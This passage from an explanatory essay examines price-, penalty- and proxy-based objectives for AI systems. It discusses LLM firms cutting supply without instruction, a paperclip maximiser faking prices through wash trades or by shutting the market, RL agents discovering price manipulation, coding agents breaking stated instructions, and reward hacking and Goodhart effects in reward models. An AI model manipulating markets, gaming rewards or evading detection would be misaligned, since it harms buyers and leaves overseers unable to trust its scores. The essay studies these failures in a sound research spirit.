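Competition between profit-seekers closes part of the gap. In the example, two rival revenue maximisers with no costs would together produce about 6.7 units. *Institutional AI* (2026) says that rivals who choose quantities usually end up somewhere between a monopoly and firms that take prices as given.

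In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put language models in charge of simulated firms. The models chose how much to produce and invest, and saw only past results. When they faced each other, they produced less than the competitive equilibrium for rival firms, and in some runs the price was at least double the equilibrium price. The same models chose well against opponents that followed a fixed rule, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that AI agents can reduce supply without anyone asking them to, though it may not carry over to newer systems, since the models tested included GPT-4, which is now old.

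The choice of formula would matter most in an automated economy under a single controller, because that economy would have no rivals. Shalizi observes that profit makes sense as a goal for one firm because it is a claim on what others produce, but an economy as a whole gains nothing by maximising its claims on itself.

### Incomes and alignment vulnerabilities

McAllester accepts that purchases give rich people more votes than poor people, and adds that illness changes how much a person needs. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. But equal incomes would still give a sick person no more votes than a healthy one, even when the sick person needs more. In a fully automated economy nobody earns wages, so every consumer's income depends on who owns the machines or on what the government pays out. Decisions about ownership and government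 payments would therefore also determine how much each consumer counts in the objective.

McAllester also asks whether automated pursuit of this goal might have "alignment vulnerabilities" as the economy evolves, but he doesn't identify any. One candidate is the self-copying machines in Ely and Szentes's model, which Hadfield and Koh report. McAllester's objective would at least register that disaster, because the score falls when human consumption falls. The weakness would lie in the agents meant to pursue the objective. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that prices can restrain agents that divert computing power from their owners' work, but less so when the diversion raises the risk of a loss to everyone.

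Another possible weakness is how prices are measured. The system has to read prices after every step, and it also influences them. If it could make a price look higher than it is, it could score well by producing things people barely want.

### Paperclips that cost one cent

The same weakness is worse when the price itself is the target. In a well-known thought experiment, a very powerful AI whose only goal is making paperclips uses up everything in reach, including people. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* presents this as showing that an AI with an innocuous goal could destroy humanity even if its designers were competent and meant no harm.

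A forum user proposed instead telling the AI to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Killing everyone would no longer work, because it would destroy the economy that gives paperclips a price. The AI would have to look after that economy as well as make paperclips.

A critic asked how the AI would know the price of a paperclip. If it uses the last sale, the price can't change once trading stops. The AI could sell one paperclip for a cent, shut down the market and cover the Earth in paperclips without lowering the price. On this reading, the instruction gives the AI a reason to end the economy that the instruction was meant to protect.

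That objection rules out using the last traded price, but price can be defined in other ways. If a price expired after a day without trades, shutting the market would leave paperclips with no price. The proposer suggested a similar fix, requiring paperclips to have this price on an active market.

The critic then asked what counts as an active market. Computer programs already do much of the trading in shares, so a definition that required human traders would exclude real markets. But if trades between programs count, the AI can create programs that sell paperclips to one another at one cent all day. These wash trades make a market look active without any real change in ownership. The AI could even set up the market to execute only orders that leave the price unchanged.

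Trading software can discover price manipulation without being taught it. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a simulated market where it had to begin and end with no holdings, so it could profit only by moving the price. A trade's lasting effect on the price grew much more slowly than the size of the trade. With their settings, ten purchases of one unit raise the price about eight times as much as one sale of ten units lowers it, so a trader can profit by buying gradually and then selling in bulk. The agent found profitable strategies by trial and error when random price swings were moderate, but no method found them when the swings were large. The researchers had chosen a market that could be manipulated, and the agent was seeking profit rather than a target price.

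One way to try to keep such tricks out is to define the market better. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (2026) argues for specifying formally how orders enter a market and match, because agents will learn whatever those rules reward. This might well prevent some kinds of manipulation on a particular exchange, but rules for matching orders don't establish whether the buyer wants a paperclip. A stricter definition could require independent people who spend their own money and are free to refuse. That would rule out wash trades, but someone would then have to define human independence for the AI, and using the price as the objective was supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary.

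The target is a poor guide even in a market with real buyers. Suppose the AI must bring the price of the earlier good, which costs $4 to make, to $4. It could do this by selling 6 units, which is the best quantity. But it could also persuade buyers that every unit is worth $5 less to them, and then sell just one. The price is $4 in both cases, but the most that buyers would be willing to pay in total for what they get drops from $42 to $4.50.

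The proposer does show that an AI that needs real prices needs people to trade, and that a world in which people keep some freedom differs from one in which they are all dead, even if it is still bad. It is less clear how many people the AI would need, and the critic joked about the last two survivors staging a sale in front of the AI's sensor to reset the market price.

The two also disagreed about whether the one-cent version is a new idea. The critic thought the difference might be mostly in how it is described, since programmers can build an AI that works internally as a market. The proposer answered that an internal market concerns how an AI thinks, while the instruction concerns what it tries to achieve. The proposer seems right, because an AI with an internal market could pursue either goal.

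### Control over one's own reward

In the main reply, the proposer gave up on closing loopholes one at a time and argued that an AI that can reason about reward systems should be able to work out that taking complete control of its own reward is a hack nobody could have been asking for. Designers could then convey one general principle instead of explaining separately what is wrong with monopolies and sham trades. The principle would also distinguish solutions that are merely unexpected, some of which are very good, from those that make the request meaningless.

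This is a persuasive reading of the instruction. Anyone told to supply one-cent paperclips who faked the sales would know that this was not the job. But an AI can understand what people meant and still have no reason to act on it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In its example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The proposer's principle would restrain an agent that wants the task done, but a reward optimiser could agree with the reasoning and fake the sales anyway. The coding agents mentioned earlier broke instructions they had just written out in their own reasoning, which suggests that understanding a request is not enough to make an AI follow it.

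Complete control also seems the wrong place to draw the line, because the monopolist in the earlier example did plenty of damage by holding back a few units, without controlling its buyers. Banning any influence would be too strict, because every sale moves the price a little. Lerner and Lange's rule avoids this problem by letting a firm move the price as long as it ignores that effect when it decides how much to make. An AI with a price target cannot follow such a rule, because its objective is to move the price.

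## Harms and prohibitions written as costs

A designer can also restrain an AI system by subtracting a penalty from its score each time it acts, instead of forbidding harmful actions. The system then decides whether the gain is worth the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to sort every possible action into allowed and forbidden. But somebody has to set the right penalty and keep it right as the system changes, and the method assumes that a large enough gain can justify any harm.

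### Taxes and limits

The factory in the earlier example earned $100 from a batch of goods while its smoke did $300 of damage to a laundry. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities by the amount of the damage. With a $300 tax, the factory would skip the batch. If the batch earned $400, the factory would pay the tax and produce it, and the gain would exceed the harm.

A government could limit the smoke instead. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) begins by showing that a price and a limit can lead to the same choice. Let q be the amount of something desirable, such as clean air, B(q) its benefit and C(q) the cost of supplying it. If each extra unit costs more and benefits people less than the one before, B − C is largest where the next unit would add as much cost as benefit. A planner who knows both curves can either order that amount or offer a price per unit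 equal to the cost of the next unit at that point. Given that price, a supplier who wants profit will choose the same amount. Finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right limit, so in principle neither is easier.

Suppose an AI agent sends x thousand automated requests a day to a small website, whose owner pays for the traffic. The requests bring the agent's user a benefit of 12x − x², so the marginal benefit is 12 − 2x per thousand requests. Without restraint, the agent stops at x = 6, where more requests would add no benefit. Its designers want it to stop at x = 2. They can impose that limit or charge the agent 8 per thousand requests. The charge leaves it with 12x − x² − 8x = 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2. The 8 is also the limit's shadow price, the amount the agent would gain per thousand extra requests if the limit were slightly looser.

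Now suppose a new version of the agent gets twice as much out of every request, so its benefit is 24x − 2x². Each extra unit is worth 24 − 4x, which equals the old charge of 8 at x = 4, so the agent doubles its traffic. The designers would have to raise the charge to 16 to bring traffic back to 2, while a limit of 2 would have kept it there without any change.

| Benefit, compared with the original | x under a charge of 8 | Charge needed for x = 2 |
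|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 4 |
| Same | 2 | 8 |
| Double | 4 | 16 |
| Ten times | 5.6 | 80 |

As the agent's abilities grow, a fixed charge matters less, and x approaches the 6 that the agent would choose if there were no charge. A weaker agent makes no requests, although its designers would have accepted two thousand.

For some benefits, no charge per unit will make the agent choose an amount between zero and its maximum. If the agent's benefit from sending x thousand requests were x² and it could send at most 6 thousand, it would send all 6 thousand at any charge below 6 per thousand and none at any charge above that. Weitzman notes this exception for activities whose returns increase with scale.

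The designers could raise the charge whenever traffic rose above 2. Weitzman accepts that the choice of method would hardly matter if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. In practice, the website's owner bears the extra traffic until the new charge takes effect. And if the designers keep adjusting the charge until x equals 2, it amounts to a limit.

### When a limit is safer than a price

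A fixed limit is not always best, because the doubled benefit is real and might justify more traffic. Whether it does depends on how quickly harm grows. The next table shows the user's benefit minus the website's harm for the improved agent. It leaves out the charge, which only lowers the agent's score. In all three rows, the harm of one more unit at x = 2 is 8, so both methods were right for the original agent.

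| Total harm | Net value under a limit of 2 | Net value under a charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8x (every unit does equal harm) | 24 | 32 |
| 2x² (harm accelerates) | 32 | 32 |
| x⁴/4 (harm accelerates sharply) | 36 | 0 |

A charge equal to the harm per unit is correct no matter how much the agent gains, provided every unit does the same harm. If the harm instead rises sharply with each unit, perhaps because the website crashes, the fixed charge wipes out the whole benefit.

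Weitzman derived the general rule for planners who are unsure of the producer's costs. In terms of the example, let g be how steeply the agent's gain from an extra unit falls as x rises, h be how steeply the harm of an extra unit rises, and σ² be the variance of the planner's error about the agent's gain. Near the optimum, the expected advantage of a price over a limit is σ²(g − h)/(2g²), so a price is better if g is larger than h, and a limit is better if h is larger. The planner's uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison, because it hurts both methods equally. Only uncertainty about the agent's gain matters, and for an AI system that is largely uncertainty about its abilities.

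Uncertainty about harm can be ignored when choosing between a price and a limit only if harm and gain vary independently. If they rise together, the case for a limit is stronger, because an agent facing a price does more when each unit does the most damage. Harm and gain could well rise together for an agent that breaks into computers, since greater skill would increase both what it takes and what it destroys.

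Weitzman also observed that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than limits can. If an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights, it would be reckless to rely on a price per flight, because too few planes might come. Limits can also be easier to check. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but easy to see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

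Prices do better than limits when many producers have different costs. A single price leads producers who can cut pollution cheaply to cut more, which a uniform limit cannot do. A company running a thousand agents on different tasks could charge them all the same price for computing power and let the most useful tasks take more. But the advantage Weitzman found for prices shrinks as the producers' costs become more alike, and disappears when those costs are perfectly correlated. Copies of one model might have costs that are almost perfectly correlated.

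Economists have generally drawn on Weitzman to favour carbon taxes over emissions permits. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) compares the two when nobody can justify a single set of probabilities. It finds that the best permit scheme outperforms the best tax if planners are severely uncertain how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises. The improved agent posed a similar problem, because doubling its benefit also changed how steeply its gains fell.

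### Penalties and the chance of detection

So far the agent has been penalized for every unit of harm, but usually somebody has to notice the harm first. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled a criminal as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If faking a test result is worth 5 points to an agent and one fake in ten is detected, the penalty has to exceed 50 points to deter it. Enforcement costs money, so Becker asked how much a society should spend on it as well as how severely to punish. *Audit Games* (2013) applies this reasoning to a hospital whose employees violate patients' privacy when it benefits them. Each violation loses the hospital money and damages its reputation, but inspections are also expensive.

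In Becker's terms, the charge of 8 per unit in the earlier example is an expected penalty. If the website detects half of the requests, the penalty for each detected unit has to be 16. If the improved agent gains twice as much and also halves its chance of detection, the penalty has to be 64. Greater ability can therefore weaken a penalty both by raising the gain and by lowering the chance of detection. A limit backed only by punishment has the same weakness. The limit in the example held because something enforced it directly, as a website does when it refuses further requests.

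### Tuning penalties during training

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Becker's model to train two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes code or declines. The auditor reads the code and either submits one test meant to expose a bug or declines. The researchers use reference tests to check whether the code is correct.

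The researchers assigned a value to each outcome: 1 for correct code that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 for wrong code that the auditor catches, 0.1 when the solver declines, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that the auditor misses. These values measure what they want, but the models train on a separate table of rewards and penalties. A controller program chooses among eight tables during training, depending on how well the resulting behaviour scores. The default table penalises the solver by 1 for a caught error, a stricter one by 1.8 and a more lenient one by 0.4.

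A single large penalty may not reduce cheating, because the auditor responds to incentives too. Suppose the solver gains 2 points by cheating and loses 10 if caught, while the auditor loses 1 point for each check and gains 10 for each catch. Their incentives balance when the solver cheats 10% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of the time. If the penalty doubles to 20, the auditor checks only 10% of the time at the new balance, and the solver still cheats 10% of the time. More checking than that would stop the cheating, and the auditor would then have nothing to gain from checks. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch would halve the cheating. Game theorists call the failure of larger penalties to reduce cheating the paradox of penalties. According to Agarwal and colleagues, experiments with people support it only in part, because heavier punishment reduces inspection but also deters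 offenders more than the theory predicts.

With the default table in place throughout training, the solver made fewer errors as it improved, and partway through training the auditor was declining to submit a test 99.7% of the time.

With changing penalties, the solver wrote wrong code for 28.6% of the problems held back from training, down from 61.9%. The final rate was 52% lower than the 59.8% reached by the best of the main comparison methods. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for a pair trained with simple fixed rewards.

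Much of the reduction came from the solver declining more often, mostly on problems it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its answers were wrong, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer every problem. But it solved fewer problems than the solver trained on fixed rewards, and by the researchers' own values, it scored worse on LiveCodeBench than the original model did before this training. They attribute the lower score to values that suited the training problems but not the new ones. A charge of 8 has much the same problem with a more capable agent.

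Small changes in a reward could have large effects. A solver trained without an auditor and rewarded 0.1 for declining a problem learned to decline almost every one. Changing the penalties may have mattered more than finding the best ones, since the controller rated all eight tables nearly equally by the end.

Agarwal and colleagues used a small model and trained each main version only once. They also had reference tests, which gave unusually clear evidence of errors. For tasks without such tests, they outline a scheme in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, so that the solver's mistakes can still be caught if the auditor flags nothing. They also recommend keeping ordinary containment and permission systems.

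### Choices with no exchange rate

An agent will accept any finite penalty in exchange for a large enough gain. If it loses 1,000 points for deleting a hospital's records, it will delete them for a gain of 1,001. Similarly, parents at some day-care centres treated a fine for lateness as the price of extra childcare. One might object that no gain could be large enough to justify the harm, or that the gain and the harm do not belong on one scale.

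The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz to illustrate the doubt about a common scale. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to be. Ordinary numerical scores cannot represent this, because raising one of two equal scores makes it the higher one.

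Ruth Chang, another philosopher, says that such options are "on a par": people can compare them, although neither is better and they are not equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor, so if one small step cannot make a comparison impossible, he can also be compared with Michelangelo. Some philosophers answer that "better" is vague, like "bald", so one option is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Others suspect that people don't know enough about the two careers.

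An objective in dollars still has to rank the careers, and one more dollar of salary could decide the order. On any of these accounts, that ranking is more precise than the facts or our knowledge justify. *Ruth Chang* (2026), Cherwell's interview with the philosopher, describes forcing a ranking on options that are on a par as a distortion of values, and acting on that ranking at scale as misalignment. Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. The distortion may do little harm to one person, since either career is reasonable, but a system that advised millions of people would push them all in the same direction.

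### Absolute priority and small risks

The objection that no gain could be enough is different, because it accepts that all the options can be ranked. Philosophers say that one good has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first. A common example is the claim that preventing mild headaches, however many, could not justify killing an innocent person.

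If an objective assigns an infinite loss to a death, it can't distinguish a small risk of death from a large one. Smith gives an example in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A doctor must choose among three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease but have different chances of killing the patient: 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the three medicines score the same, and the doctor may choose any of them.

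A better method is to give each outcome two numbers and compare the second numbers only when the first ones tie, as in alphabetical order. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The three medicines' expected first numbers are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the safest one ranks highest. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies utilities of this kind to severe environmental harms.

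But almost every action carries some risk of death. If a short drive to buy painkillers has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, its first number is −0.00000001, so the drive ranks as worse than any number of headaches. An AI agent with such an objective would put all its effort into tiny reductions in the risk of death. The second number, which covers everything else its users want, would count only when two actions carried exactly the same risk.

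*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that defenders of giving absolute priority to avoiding a harm have three options, all bad. They can forbid every action that has some chance of causing the harm, but that rules out nearly everything. They can forbid only actions that are certain to cause it, and then almost any action is allowed. Or they can set a threshold, but then two permissible actions can add up to a forbidden one. With a threshold of 1%, an agent may take either of two 0.9% risks, but together they create a risk of about 1.8%. An agent could exploit this by dividing one dangerous plan into small steps.

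One reply is to forbid only intentional harm, since an agent may know its own intentions even when it cannot predict every side effect. Huemer answers that the agent may still be unsure whether the person it means to harm is innocent, so the prohibition must still deal with probabilities. He allows that the strategy might work for a prohibition whose breach an agent can recognise with certainty, but doubts that any widely held theory can be defended this way. Software may offer better cases, because a program can check almost perfectly whether an agent is about to write to a particular file. An absolute ban on that action needn't paralyse the agent. However, writing to the file is only a proxy for the harm, and the agent may be able to do the same damage without it.

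Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual rather than the total risk. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a just war in more than one way but must not impose more than a 10% risk on any innocent person. This rule forbids him to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but allows him to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, which is certain to kill a million innocent people.

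Smith suggests ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some very low threshold before comparing the two numbers. This makes the drive to the pharmacy permissible. But it would also allow someone to treat a headache with a pill from an enormous pile that contains one poisoned pill. Worse, if the agent lists each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome is improbable enough to ignore. Smith therefore proposes judging risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive is abnormal, whereas picking the poisoned pill is presumably no stranger than picking any other. It is less clear how a computer would calculate abnormality.

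Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If a death counts as much as 10 million headaches, a one-in-100-million risk of death counts as much as a tenth of a headache, and the drive is worthwhile. This handles small risks sensibly, but it again gives death a finite weight, so an agent with enough to gain will accept a death.

A limit on an agent's total risk would avoid that and also stop the agent from splitting up a dangerous plan. Huemer objects that if risks were added up this way, whether a jury could convict would depend on how many people other juries had already convicted. The objection seems weaker for copies of an AI model run by one company. The copies could share a fixed allowance of risk, as factories share emissions permits, and the shadow price of using it would rise automatically as they became more capable. Someone would still have to estimate the risks and set the allowance,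 and a believer in absolute priority would say that any allowance above zero gives up the principle.

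## Why choosing by a proxy weakens its link to the goal

The highway simulation showed that a proxy can be correlated with the true value overall and still be a poor guide to how good the highest-scoring option is. That option often scores highest partly because the proxy overestimates its value. Prices, penalties and learned rewards all have this weakness, because a system that maximises any of them chooses among options with extreme scores.

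### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism is the most basic of the four that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large difference between the proxy and the goal. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with an auction for an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bid equals $10 plus a random error that averages zero, so bids are correct on average, but the winning bid tends to be too high because the winner is probably someone who overestimated. If there are ten bidders and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2, the winning bid averages about $13.

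In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that held in ordinary cases stops holding where the proxy is extreme, which can happen without any random error. Suppose a purchasing agent learns from wines costing $10 to $40 that more expensive bottles taste better, and then orders the most expensive bottle it can find. At $5,000, the price mostly reflects rarity and collectors' interest. In this example the relationship itself changes beyond some point, but Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where one relationship holds everywhere and people have fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data.

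An agent can also act on the world instead of picking among existing options. In the causal mechanism, this action breaks the link between proxy and goal. A city might use house prices to measure how pleasant its districts are, since people pay more to live in pleasant places. If the council raises prices by blocking new homes, the districts do not become more pleasant. This can happen even if the council measured prices correctly and understood the housing market perfectly.

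In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different goals breaks the link. Arbital gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants rearrange the balance sheet until the figure is as high as the legal definition allows, which makes it a worse guide to the bank's stability. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "cobra effect" when the person who set the measure also created the incentive. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

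### Random errors and rare exploits

How much selection helps or harms depends on the kind of error. Let the score M equal the true value V plus an independent error, with both V and the error normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value of an option that scores m. In this case it reduces to:

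E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error)).

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score overstates the option's value, but the top scorer is still the best choice, and searching through more options still helps.

Now suppose the score is exactly right for 999 options in every 1,000, and the values of those options follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The other option in every 1,000 is an exploit, which scores 10 but is worth −1. The table shows the average result under each proxy when a system picks the top scorer. For the noisy proxy, both V and the error have a standard deviation of 1.

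| Options searched | Noisy proxy: top score | Noisy proxy: true value | Proxy with exploits: top score | Proxy with exploits: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −1.0 |

The second proxy does better when there are only ten options, because they rarely include an exploit. With ten thousand options, there is almost always an exploit, and it is chosen. The overall correlation does not reveal this problem, since across all options the proxy with exploits has a correlation of about 0.94 with the true value, compared with 0.71 for the noisy proxy.

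Even normally distributed errors can lead to bad choices if they are larger for some options than for others. Arbital describes a choice among ten actions, five that gain $10 each and five that lose $20 each. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about 90% of the time. It could discount each estimate according to its uncertainty, but it would have to know those uncertainties, and a wide search tends to find options whose uncertainty the agent has underestimated.

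*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is too high by the same amount for every option, it still ranks them all correctly, so the error is harmless. Errors matter when they are concentrated among the options that maximisation favours.

### Heavy tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of selecting by a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is compared with the tail of the goal. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. In a normal distribution, it falls much faster.

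Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normal, more selection keeps helping, although within the selected group the proxy gradually becomes useless for distinguishing better options from worse ones. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, selection helps up to a point and then makes no difference. If the error follows a power law instead, the expected value of the goal rises and then falls as selection increases.

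For such heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. When the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is around the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

If errors are independent of true value, however, high scorers cannot be worse on average than options picked at random, because an option with a higher true value needs less luck to reach any given score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected true value under extreme selection falls back to that of a random pick. For selection to do worse than random, as in the exploit example, large errors have to go together with low true values.

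Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do not assume that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps helping however they are correlated. But they construct another case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is lowest, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. In that case a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so heavier tails are not always worse.

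Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that developers who cannot write down the goal also cannot know the tail of the error, so they cannot predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They also consider the harmful case a plausible default. The first claim is more convincing. Developers who don't know the tail cannot rule out harm, but that doesn't show harm is likely, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. There may be more reason to worry about prices, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite arguments that heavy tails are common in economics. They add that an algorithm influential enough to change its surroundings may create heavy tails itself.

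### Measured curves for reward models

Researchers have measured the rise and fall most thoroughly in reward models, the learned scorers that developers use to train chatbots. Human judgements are expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

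They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, and the first peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results well up to n = 60,000.

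Normally distributed noise cannot by itself make the gold score peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the extremal mechanism. Optimisation led to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from, and features the proxy ignored may start to matter in such answers. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

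The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one, based on experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached through optimisation grew extremely slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The paper's theory, which treats the values of answers as independent normal draws, also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments selected among answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the rule on a model in training.

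In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models using other language models as judges to compare pairs of stories. In one run with a judge trained for the task, the stories' gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. A model trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached 542 at that point, so the task-trained judge had led to worse stories.

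Accuracy was also a poor way to choose a judge. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly produced models with higher peak ratings. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not explain the difference in ratings. The gold model was a proxy for good writing, based on Reddit votes, and a high rating from it did not guarantee variety. In one setup, 94% of the stories the model wrote when its rating peaked began with the same line.

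### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the new model's KL divergence from a trusted model. This assumes the proxy is reliable for the trusted model's usual behaviour, and that a small divergence keeps the new model near that behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score the model could reach at a given divergence.

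Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty is based on the new model's divergence from a trusted model, which depends on how often each model gives each answer, not on how highly the answer scores. Suppose the trusted model produces a glitch once in a million answers, and the proxy gives the glitch a score of a billion. A new model that produces it once in a thousand answers has a divergence of only 0.006, but its average score rises from about a thousand to about a million, even if none of its other answers improve.

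The penalty works if errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit. The true value can then grow without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, though they doubt that real errors are independent. Capping the reward would also prevent this kind of failure.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different penalty, which builds on their definition of a proxy. If r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward under a baseline policy, they prove that

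gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations under the baseline policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the baseline's. It rises much more than KL divergence when something rare becomes common. In the glitch example, χ² is about 1, while KL divergence is 0.006.

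In the earlier exploit example, a system that always picks an exploit has a χ² of 999. The formula guarantees only that the true value falls by no more than about 1.0, which is almost exactly how far it falls. A system that picks at random among all options scoring at least 2 has a χ² of about 41, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.46. The actual gain is 2.2.

To use this guarantee, someone has to know or estimate the correlation, and the new policy must not do anything the baseline never does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of reward hacking to prove a guarantee for its method of correcting a proxy.

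The penalty also has to cover the situations that actions lead to. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked close to normal treatment but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on actions alone, the best health score was −73,400, no better than under the baseline treatment. The best score rose to −47,600 with a χ² penalty on situations and actions together.

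### Stopping early and combining proxies

Optimising less can help, as the system that accepts any option scoring at least 2 also shows. It averages 2.2 however many options it searches, because only about one in 24 acceptable options is an exploit. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 1.5. But choosing a good threshold requires knowing roughly how common exploits are.

Maier and colleagues recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity. But a stopping point that suits one model may be too late for another. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge that reasoned before rating, a 4-billion-parameter model's ratings peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter model's around step 130. Gao and colleagues had seen no such difference between the two model sizes they compared. Too much caution can also lower the gold rating a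 model reaches. In another of Raychev and colleagues' tests, the peak gold rating was 357 under the tightest restriction on how far the model could move, and 1,122 under the loosest.

Developers can also collect fresh feedback on the model's new answers and retrain the proxy. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes these gains as diminishing. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Retraining also doesn't remove the loss from random noise.

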